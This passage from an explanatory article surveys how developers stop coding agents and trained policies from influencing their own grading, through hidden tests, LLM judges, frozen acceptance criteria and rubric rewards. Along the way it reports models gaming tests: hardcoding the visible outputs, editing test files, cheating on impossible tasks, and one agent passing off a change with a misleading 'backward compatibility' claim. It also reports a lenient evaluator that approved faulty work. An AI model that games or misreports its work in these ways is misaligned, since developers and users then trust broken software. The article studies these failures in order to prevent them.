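| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features work separately but not together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Accepts invalid programs |

Only the first is clearly gaming. The inspection of finished programs found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features failing to work together were much more common. The third program is especially hard to call gaming, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision for a separate project and never optimised it against the visible tests. That project's large test suite contained valid programs, so it didn't check whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

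Khalifa and colleagues warn against this inference and give examples from the same kind of evaluation. One model had to write a function that adds up squares. Its function returned 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9], and 0 for any other list. Those were the two visible tests, so this is reward hacking. In another task, the model had to rearrange a list and reduce its numbers so that the list started at 1 and never rose by more than 1 from one number to the next. It wrote a general method but forgot to set the first number to 1. The program still passed the three visible tests because each already contained a 1. Khalifa and colleagues classify this as an ordinary bug.

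GPT-5-nano acts as a judge, checking programs that pass the visible tests for copied values or constant answers. Its agreement with human reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. That is high enough to be useful, but the judge and the reviewers still disagree on many cases.

The results on model strength also suggest that the gap and deliberate cheating are different things. Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, but Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on the impossible tasks, which no agent can pass honestly. Newer Claude models were an exception, cheating less than an older one. The May 2026 version of *EvilGenie*, which includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time. Rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, but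 this may be because the problems stayed the same and newer models could solve more of them without cheating.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores matters even when the agent fails the hidden tests because it lacks skill, not because it memorised answers. A developer who sees a 100% visible score and ships the SQL database has a broken product in both cases. The remedy differs, though, because hiding tests can remove the reward for memorising answers but cannot give an agent the skill it lacks.

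### Held-out tests compared with a judge

A developer could ask a language model to inspect the code instead of using held-out tests. *EvilGenie* compared the two methods using contest problems and three commercial coding agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Held-out tests added very little. Across all the problems, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacking and three as heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs but do not solve the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one held-out test.

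Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test because the tests for those problems covered too few kinds of input. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no case that the reviewers knew of. But the reviewers checked mainly what some detector had already flagged, so these figures would not include a kind of cheating that every method missed. The comparison of judges also contained only 12 confirmed cases.

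Contest problems are also short, so a judge can read the code easily. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to find cheating, the judges caught 86–89% of cases on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where solutions can involve many files. In one missed case, the agent said its code preserved "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted this although the change defeated the purpose of the task. Such explanations don't affect held-out tests, which only run the code. Held-out tests are therefore likely to add more to what a judge catches on large projects than they did in *EvilGenie*, though nobody has yet made the same comparison there. They also cost less to run than a judge, so a developer could use them as a first filter.

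### Checking the examples a policy learns from

A check outside the policy's reach can also help before reinforcement learning starts. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their number puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini to use as training examples for smaller models. They kept the 15,599 that passed the version of the test file that o4-mini returned. About 1.2% of these were cheats, and most of them passed because o4-mini had changed the files the filter relied on.

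They trained smaller models on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning, still rewarding any solution that passed the editable test. One 7-billion-parameter model then cheated on 96% of puzzles. When the researchers checked every example against the original puzzle and removed the cheats, the same model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning. It solved about 78% of puzzles correctly, the best result of any remedy they tried. The reward was just as easy to exploit in both cases, so the difference came from the examples.

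But clean examples don't guarantee that a model won't cheat. Two of the eight models in the study learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing any of o4-mini's solutions. For models like those, the developer also has to protect the test that determines the reward.

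## Fixing the acceptance criteria before work begins

Hiding tests stops a policy from fitting its work to the criteria, but somebody can still fit the criteria to the work. Suppose a tester with no stake in the score writes tests for a finished date parser. The request didn't specify whether "03/04/2026" means 3 April or 4 March, so she runs the parser, sees 4 March, and records that as the right answer. She does the same for a dozen other ambiguous inputs. The parser passes all her tests because they record what it already does, including its mistakes. Her independence from the agent didn't prevent this. Writing the tests before the parser existed would have, because she would have had no output to copy.

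Choosing the criteria after the work is done can raise the score a lot. Suppose users might reasonably want 20 things from the parser, the finished parser does 12 of them, and the list of criteria has room for ten. If the ten were drawn at random beforehand, the parser would meet six on average, and would meet all ten in about one draw in 2,800. Somebody who picks the criteria after watching the parser run can choose ten that it meets, which gives it a score of 100%.

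Frozen criteria also have an advantage over hidden ones because the agent can read them while it works. They can specify details that the written task leaves open, which the agent would have to guess if the tests were hidden.

### Preregistration in science

Scientists have a similar problem. A researcher who sees the data first can choose a hypothesis that fits them, which psychologists call HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* lists HARKing among the likely reasons why so many published studies support their main hypothesis. Others are leaving negative results unpublished and p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

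*Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis and the analysis plan before collecting the data. In a *Registered Report*, a journal also reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

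Timing alone can't explain the whole 52-point difference. Registered Reports also prevent journals from rejecting papers because their results are negative, and Scheel and colleagues consider reduced publication bias and fewer false positives both plausible explanations. Researchers also chose which format to use, so those who chose Registered Reports may have been testing less likely hypotheses. The comparison still supports freezing the criteria, but it also suggests that developers should report every run. A developer who froze the criteria, ran an agent 20 times and published only the best run would reintroduce publication bias.

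In a Registered Report, the researchers write the plan and the reviewers only check it. Anthropic later used a similar arrangement for coding agents.

### The procedure

Freezing a contract for an agent takes six steps:

1. *Draft.* Somebody turns the request into criteria that a verifier can observe. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives this job to a separate "Contract Author". Each group of criteria records the user's action, the expected and forbidden outcomes, the earlier behaviour that must survive, the choices left to the builder, and a check that a program can run.
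2. *Review.* A second agent or a person compares the draft with the original request. In the same benchmark, the reviewer also confirms that the checks run and that public interfaces expose everything they need.
3. *Freeze.* The developer stores the contract under a version number, where the policy can't edit it.
4. *Build.* The policy does the work.
5. *Grade.* The verifier applies the frozen version.
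6. *Amend.* If a criterion turns out to be wrong, a rule written in advance determines who may change it and what happens to the scores already given.

The freeze has to include the scoring rule as well as the criteria. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyFrontBench*, show why with 100 web applications for agents to build. Their contracts divide each application into tasks and mark some tasks as core and some criteria as mandatory. Let $y_j$ be 1 if the work meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, let $A$ be the share of a core task's criteria that the work meets, and let $M$ be the set of its mandatory criteria. The core task passes if

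$$A \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad y_j = 1 \text{ for every } j \in M.$$

An application succeeds only if it runs and every core task passes. With $\tau = 0.80$, the five models tested averaged a task score of 87.69% on the test set but built a successful application only 51.52% of the time. One financial dashboard scored 90.48% even though it turned a negative transfer into a positive one and asked the user to confirm it.

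A developer who could choose between these measures after seeing the results could call the same applications very good or mediocre. The choice of threshold also affects the success rate, which was 58.22% with $\tau = 0.75$ and 44.89% with $\tau = 0.90$ on the 30 problems that Qiao and colleagues set aside for such decisions. They used those problems to choose $\tau = 0.80$ and fixed it before scoring the other 70.

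### Anthropic's sprint contracts

An agent that works for hours needs a definition of "finished" that lasts from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) presented an early solution in which a first agent turns the request into a list of features, each with test steps and a flag that starts as "not passing". Later sessions build the features one at a time. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 features, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of Anthropic's post. The coding agent's instructions included the rule "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

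In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about their work at Anthropic, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) explain that the team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. The rule and the format discourage edits but don't prevent them. The coding agent also ran the test steps and changed the flags itself, so the policy still verified its own work, even though the criteria were written before the work began.

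In March 2026, Anthropic described a more elaborate harness in *Harness design for long-running application development*. A *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The planner leaves out technical detail because a mistake there would spread through everything built later. A *generator* writes the program in stages called sprints, and an *evaluator* tests the running program by clicking through it as a user would.

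Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator could object to excessive scope, weak tests or missing edge cases, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". The generator wrote code only after they agreed. The evaluator then tested the result against the contract and also graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint failed if any of those four grades was below the threshold.

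An Anthropic engineer tried the harness on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. A single agent given the same request produced a program that looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The engineer could play the game the harness produced, up to a wall that was too high to jump.

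The harness cost over 20 times as much as the solo run. Prabaker and Wilson say the harness run took about six hours and cost about $200, which implies that the solo run cost less than about $10.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the contract, because it covers only one request and the two runs also differed in the planner, the evaluator and the amount spent. Prabaker and Wilson attribute the decisive difference to the evaluator's attempt to play the game. The contract did make the evaluator's feedback more useful, because a failed criterion identified the exact behaviour the generator had to fix.

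A detailed contract also helps little if the verifier is lenient. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, argued that they were minor, and approved the work anyway. It also tended to test superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. The grading became reasonable only after several rounds, and some bugs in deeply nested features still got through.

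### When the scored agent drafts the contract

Anthropic's generator drafted the contract for its own work. The procedure separated the criteria from the work in time, but it separated authorship only partly. A reviewer reduces the advantage of drafting weak criteria without removing it. In the date parser example, let $c_0$ be the share of faulty parsers that the agent's draft tests would catch, and suppose the reviewer closes a share $r$ of the remaining gap. The final tests catch $c_0 + r(1-c_0)$ of the faulty parsers. If a share $p$ of the agent's parsers are correct, its average reward is

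$$R = p + (1-p)(1-r)(1-c_0).$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $r = 0.6$, a strict draft earns 0.60 and an empty one earns 0.76. Without the reviewer, the empty draft would earn 1.00. Training on this reward would still favour weak drafts. The runs Anthropic describes used prompting, not training, so they don't show whether that would happen.

The rule for settling disagreements also matters. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) tried a similar contract on five tasks. Three plans passed the first review, according to the paper's table (the text gives 80%). The reviewer noticed that a plan for a technical blog post had left out the charts, and the plan's score rose from 0.70 to 0.88 after revision. For a web dashboard, the two agents still disagreed after three rounds, so the system proceeded with the generator's revised plan. Under this rule, a generator that keeps disagreeing for three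 rounds gets the criteria it proposed. A developer could avoid this by using the reviewer's version or asking a person to decide.

Anthropic dropped the sprints after it released Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had improved, not because the contracts had failed. The sprints had divided a long build into pieces that the earlier model could manage, and the new model worked coherently for over two hours without them. The evaluator now tested the finished build instead of grading each sprint, and the generator could then make repairs.

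Without sprints there were no sprint contracts, so the planner's specification became the standard set in advance. When the harness built a music production program in a test, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification called for it. The generator had no part in writing that specification, so the simpler harness may separate writing the criteria from doing the work better than the sprint contracts did, but its criteria are less precise.

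### Keeping the builder out of the drafting

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents build 108 browser games. A separate agent writes each game's acceptance criteria after the rest of the specification is final and before any version of the game exists. A "spec reader" then splits each criterion into smaller items and freezes them. The criteria are part of the specification, so the builders can read them.

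The test code has to be written after the build, because each builder organises its program differently. To check the delay before an attack, for example, the tests read a stored duration in one game and compare two timestamps in another. Writing tests this late again risks copying the program's behaviour, so Bai and colleagues require expected values to come only from the specification. A reviewer may revise the test code once but may not change the frozen criteria.

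Criteria that the tests can't evaluate, perhaps because of a technical error, don't count towards a game's score. A game that passes 12 of 20 equally weighted criteria, fails four, and has four that couldn't be evaluated would therefore score 75%. JoyFrontBench counts missing criteria as failures, which would give 60%. Excluding these criteria avoids penalizing a builder for someone else's faulty test, but it could also reward a program that is hard to inspect.

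Qiao and colleagues tested their contracts before freezing them. Two reviewers independently checked that every criterion followed from the specification, and a third settled disagreements. A coding model then built each application, and people tried the main tasks by hand. If this exposed a gap in the specification, the team revised it and had the model rebuild the application. The team froze the specifications and criteria once the reviewers accepted the result. Unlike the game builders, the agents the team later scored couldn't see the criteria.

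*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) contains 110 programming tasks in the Unreal game engine. The researchers ran trials with the same eleven combinations of model and software that they would later score, inspected the failures, and revised the tests and instructions. They then froze the tests, had every system solve every task again, and graded only the new submissions.

| Contract | Who wrote the criteria | What happened before the freeze | Could the builder read them? |
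|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint contract (Anthropic) | The generator | The evaluator reviewed the draft | Yes |
| 3D GameDev Arena (Bai and colleagues) | A separate agent | A spec reader split the criteria into items | Yes |
| JoyFrontBench (Qiao and colleagues) | The benchmark team | Human review and trial builds by a coding model | No |
| GameEngineBench (La and colleagues) | The researchers, with AI help | Trial runs by the systems to be scored, and expert review | No |

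Solving the tasks again stops the researchers from adjusting a test to suit a submission they will grade. But the scored systems' habits could still influence the tests. If all eleven made the same mistake in the trial runs, a reviser might have concluded that the test was too strict. The results give little sign of this, since all eleven failed the same 43 tasks and the best system solved only 46.4% of all tasks. Two experts also reviewed 195 of the graded submissions and upheld every verdict.

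Claude Opus 4.8 helped write the hidden tests, and two of the eleven systems used that model. The better of the two solved 31.8% of the tasks, so the overlap gave it no obvious advantage.

### When the frozen criteria are wrong

People know least about a project before it starts, so criteria written then may be wrong. Wilson recalls that Anthropic's 2025 harness could list hundreds of features at the outset, which forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Even well-known coding benchmarks contain faulty tests. Correct criteria can also leave out something important. On 3D GameDev Arena, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the frozen functional criteria, but GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high on player preference.

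Amending the acceptance criteria after work begins can bias the score even if every amendment is correct. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, but faulty tests reject five of its correct solutions and accept five of its wrong ones, so its score is still 60. If the developer investigates only the failures and repairs the five tests that rejected correct solutions, the score rises to 65. The tests are better, but the score is less accurate because the developer never checked the passes for faults.

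*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gives agents the same final requirements through different sequences of messages. Before freezing the benchmark, the researchers repaired tasks using evidence from trying out the tests. For example, one deliberately faulty change, meant to check that the tests would reject it, turned out to be empty, so they replaced it. After the freeze, their rule let them document a known flaw but not repair it in response to the models' results. They worried that they might otherwise clean up the difficult cases more thoroughly than the cases agents already passed.

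This rule suits a benchmark, which can survive a few known faults. It suits a customer's project less well, because the customer needs working software more than a clean comparison. Several looser rules limit the damage that amendments can do:

- *Keep the old verdict.* Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, ties each verdict to a particular version of the work and of the verifier. A correction creates a new version and leaves the old verdict in place. If a developer treats contracts the same way, anyone can compare the scores before and after an amendment.
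- *Grade everybody again.* An amendment should apply to every attempt, including those that passed. For a benchmark, the GameEngineBench rule of collecting fresh submissions is safer still.
- *Set conditions for removing a test.* OpenStack's *Tempest Test Removal Procedure*, used by an open-source cloud computing project, asks for a link to the test's new location and a check of the project's database of test results. It also rules out removal if an outside user depends on the test.
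- *Plan the changes in advance.* In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, the requirements change during the work, but the whole sequence is in the contract before the freeze. The agent receives feedback about failed checks, and this feedback can't change what the contract requires.

Preregistration uses a less strict version of the first rule. Researchers may depart from their plan, but they should report and justify the change so that readers can judge the original plan and the new analysis separately.

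Amendments can also confuse the agent that has to follow them. Wu and colleagues found 100 cases in which an agent succeeded when it received all the requirements in one message. In 35 of them, the agent failed when the same final requirements arrived through at least one of four other message sequences. Two of those sequences replaced or cancelled an earlier requirement, while the other two only repeated the requirements or split them across messages.

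The figure probably overstates the effect of revisions. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of four further attempts would fail at least one of them about 34% of the time, even if the message sequence made no difference. Average success was almost the same, at 78.8% for the single message and 78.7% across the other four. Even so, giving the agent a clean copy of the current contract after each amendment takes little effort, and the agent then doesn't have to work out which earlier requirements still apply.

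Any amendment rule lets the policy influence its criteria again if the policy's failures or arguments can trigger a change. Even an honest agent will mostly notice faulty criteria when it fails them, because it has no reason to complain about a test that wrongly passes its work. Its requests can therefore all be justified and still raise its score, as in the example with 100 tasks. A developer can reduce this bias by having somebody else judge each request against the original specification, without seeing the agent's work or its explanation, and by auditing a sample of the criteria that the agent passed.

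## Rubrics and checklists written by someone other than the policy

No program can check whether a reply to a worried patient is good advice, so there is no test to hide or freeze. Developers usually have a judge rate each such answer from 1 to 10, or use a *reward model*, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, to predict which answer people would prefer. Neither method specifies what a good answer to a given question contains. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting, which a policy can exploit by padding its answers.

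One proposal is to write a separate rubric for each prompt and reward the policy for meeting it. The judge then answers narrow questions such as "Does the reply recommend a dose?", and a doctor who disagrees with the standard can see which line to change. A person or another model writes the rubric, so the policy can't set itself an easy standard. In the main experiments with this method, the criteria were also frozen before training began and hidden from the policy when it answered.

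### From prompt to policy update

The developer gives each prompt to a rubric writer, usually a language model stronger than the policy. The writer may also get a *reference answer* from an expert or a strong model. Gunjal and colleagues asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, each clear enough to check without outside knowledge, and got 7.5 on average. The writer labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a *pitfall*, meaning a common mistake. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a medical system, also retrieves similar cases and possible criteria for the writer to use as examples.

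Some developers then filter the rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (2025) starts from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and keeps only rubrics that agree with that preference. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applied a strict version of this check to rubrics that clinicians wrote for AI-generated medical notes. Each clinician chose the best and worst of three to five notes and then wrote a rubric. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score in three runs was above the worst note's highest. Of the clinicians' 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, so even an expert's criteria may not work when a judge applies them.

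During training, the policy writes several answers to each prompt (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments), and the judge checks them against the rubric. The reward for an answer $\hat{y}$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A unit test is the special case with a single criterion. The policy update then favours the answers with above-average rewards.

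Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, but it lets the judge decide how much each criterion counts, which is part of the rubric writer's job.

### Two medical answers scored by one rubric

One of Gunjal and colleagues' prompts describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total need of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table scores two invented answers on five of the rubric's seven criteria, slightly shortened. Answer A shows the calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves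 out the calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risk of overcorrection | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 9 |

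The positive weights add up to 17, so dividing by them gives A a reward of 0.41 and B 0.53. Dividing by all five weights, as the formula is written, would give a perfect answer 17/16, or 1.06. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this by rewording each pitfall so that a good answer meets it. They also replaced the writer's weights with fixed ones: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. On that scale A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.60.

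If both answers are in the same training group, the update favours B. But A recommends about five times the reference dose and still gets 0.40, more than a vague answer would get. If the policy's other answers are vague, training will push it towards A.

The rewording can also create criteria that a blank answer would meet, such as Gunjal and colleagues' own example, "The response avoids misinformation".

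### What a rubric adds, and what a reference answer adds

In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini applied both. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The best rubric method beat training on the judge's ratings made without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. Applying the same four generic criteria, such as correctness and concision, to every prompt worked less well.

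GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers at the end, so part of that gain may come from the policy learning what this judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain that way, because each question has a fixed right answer.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

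| What the judge used | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, only the rubric writer used the reference answer. A rubric alone added 8.1 points, a reference answer alone added 7.8, and the two together added 12.0. The paper describes even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating answers against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. The case for rubrics is therefore strongest where no good reference answer exists, or where a developer can use one to write the rubric.

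Using weaker models to write the rubrics lowered scores surprisingly little. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, those from GPT-4o-mini to 32.7%, and those from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model about the size of the policy, to 31.9%. Rubrics from the larger Qwen-32B-Instruct led to a slightly lower score, 31.1%. Scores varied by 3.1 points across the six rubric writers, while giving o3-mini the reference answers raised its result by 3.5 points, from 32.4% to 35.9%. Access to the reference answers therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of model. None of these models gained anything from writing an easy rubric, so the small model's result is weak evidence about a policy that is rewarded under its own criteria.

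The score was 37.2% with or without negative criteria ("pitfalls"). The researchers suggest that this is because models have difficulty predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Dropping the category labels raised the score to 38.8%.

### Checklists for ordinary instructions

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 130,000 everyday requests to chatbots. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist for each request and also judged the answers, and the main policy was the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge scored each item 25 times from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the answer contains a certain word, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They then trained the policy on pairs of answers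 to the same request, making the higher-scoring answer more likely.

Training with checklist-based judging improved the policy on all five benchmarks, and it was the only method tested that did. On FollowBench, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, and the score on InFoBench rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with the same 72-billion-parameter judge but no checklist lowered the InFoBench score to 76.1%. Both setups used the same judge and the same policy, so the difference is good evidence that explicit criteria help.

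The title overstates the results, though. Skywork, a leading reward model, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5% to 44.8%, while checklists raised it only to 36.2%. Checklists raised the scores on all three tests of detailed constraints, whereas Skywork raised the InFoBench score to 82.0% but lowered the scores on FollowBench and IFEval, which mainly tests formatting rules.

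Viswanathan and colleagues varied what the writer saw, though they did not report results for a weaker writer in their main experiments. In one version, the writer saw only the request. In the other, it also saw answers of varying quality from four smaller models and listed the ways an answer could fail. The second version scored 75.3% on FollowBench, against 72.8% for the first, but showed no benefit on InFoBench.

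Showing the writer some answers therefore seems to help it anticipate mistakes, but it also weakens the separation that freezing is meant to provide. One of the four models was Qwen2.5-7B, the model the policy was derived from, so the policy's tendencies could have influenced the criteria. Writing criteria from the request alone avoids this, but those criteria may only repeat the request.

The researchers also had to add one general item to every checklist, requiring a direct and relevant answer, because policies in early runs had sometimes written an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. This is an example of the hacking that can develop during training.

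### Human authors

Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, and a language model, GPT-4.1, only decides whether an answer meets them. *Health-SCORE* (2026) summarises a check of GPT-4.1's judgements on 60,896 examples. The model agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes, and it never ranked in the bottom third. This supports letting a model do the marking, but doesn't show whether a model could have written the criteria.

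Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on physicians' rubrics. It scored 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% for a policy trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers. One might have expected the physicians' rubrics to produce the higher score, because the test's rubrics came from the same source.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with one that people preferred, and had experts write two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Seven models then judged the pairs, picking the preferred answer 47–60% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves and 73–85% of the time with the experts' rubrics. The gap was 22 to 28 points for every model, and sampling more rubrics or revising them did not close it.

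The models mostly missed requirements that the request left unstated. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded one that assumed 3% and did the arithmetic. They did worse on safety: Gemini-3-Flash was right on 25–29% of safety pairs with its own rubrics and about 90% with the experts', which spelled out when to refuse. Viswanathan and colleagues also found that checklist scores matched people's safety preferences poorly, and they advise against using their method as a substitute for safety training.

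Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap on ordinary requests is probably smaller. They also measured judging rather than training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on both kinds of rubric in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Policies trained on human-written rubrics scored higher than those trained on o3-mini's on seven of nine measures, by up to 9.4 points, and lower on the other two by less than half a point.

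In Shah and colleagues' study, by contrast, a model's rubrics eventually agreed with clinicians' rubrics on the ranking of medical notes about as well as clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In later experiments, tau was 0.42–0.46 between a clinician's rubric and o3's, and 0.38–0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics. This result is weaker than it looks, because the notes had improved so much that the median score was about 95%, which left little difference between them to rank. In the first four experiments, clinicians had agreed with each other better than with the model. The lead team also works for Canvas Medical, which makes the system they evaluated, although most of the researchers' named affiliations are outside the company.

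Differences in what the rubric writers could consult explain much of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' models had only the request. The model in Shah and colleagues' study had the transcript of the appointment and the patient's chart, and in Gunjal and colleagues' study, o3-mini did best when it had a reference answer. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Its automated method won 70% of its comparisons with other rubrics, while rubrics from a model's memory won 40% and human-written rubrics won 28%, though the comparison comes from the method's own developers.

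Models also tend to write longer lists than human experts do. On a set of HealthBench prompts, the physicians averaged 14.7 criteria, while *Rubricon* (2026), a rubric generator, averaged 23.4. Each extra criterion reduces the share of the reward that depends on the essential ones. In RubricBench, between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics, though some of these may have been reasonable requirements that the experts left out.

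### Three principles for robust rubric rewards

A good rubric still fails if the judge applies it badly. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that noted an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but still preferred that answer for its explanation. In training, a policy can learn to exploit such errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose three principles to limit this and test them on questions about images.

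*Criteria that a program can check are preferable.* A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or an option letter, and a program compares it with the target. The value must come from the answer itself. If the model instead decides whether the answer "correctly states that the man is wearing a red hat" and passes a yes or no to the program, the result still depends on the model's judgement. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's data were checkable this way, and the judge scored the rest.

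*Show the judge only what it needs.* The model that extracts a value never sees the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the answer. It doesn't see the image either, because it might work out the solution itself and credit the policy with it. Yu and colleagues tested these precautions with faulty answers, 250 of each kind:

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, adversarial answers |
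|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Judge also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Nothing withheld | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The four set-ups are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested them only on such answers would see no reason for the precautions. The improvements on faulty answers are modest, and even the full method gives undeserved credit on 18% of adversarial checks.

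When separate rewards are combined in a plain weighted sum, success on minor criteria can make up for failure on an essential one. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. They also spread out scores that are close together. If three answers score 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 on a criterion, all above the pass threshold, their scores become 0.50, 0.78 and 1.00, so the differences between them count. If every answer is below the threshold, none can rise above 0.50, which stops the best of a bad group from getting full credit.

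Under this rule, the answer that recommends 780 mEq of bicarbonate would get 0 instead of 0.41. But the safer answer would also get 0, because the rubric labels the calculation essential too, and there would be no difference in score to train on. The rule makes the writer's choice of labels much more important, since marking too many criteria as essential removes the partial credit that makes rubrics useful.

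Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three sets of questions, using rubrics merged from drafts by several leading models. The model's average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when it was trained on final answers alone. The advantage of 0.8 to 1.7 points is for the method as a whole, so it doesn't show how much each principle contributed to training.

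### The range of methods in 2026

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) arranges current methods by how specific their criteria are to the prompt. At the general end, Constitutional AI applies the same written principles to every prompt. Other methods, such as Gunjal and colleagues', use criteria written for each prompt, and some use criteria written for each step of the policy's reasoning. Researchers have also applied rubrics to agents, images and speech.

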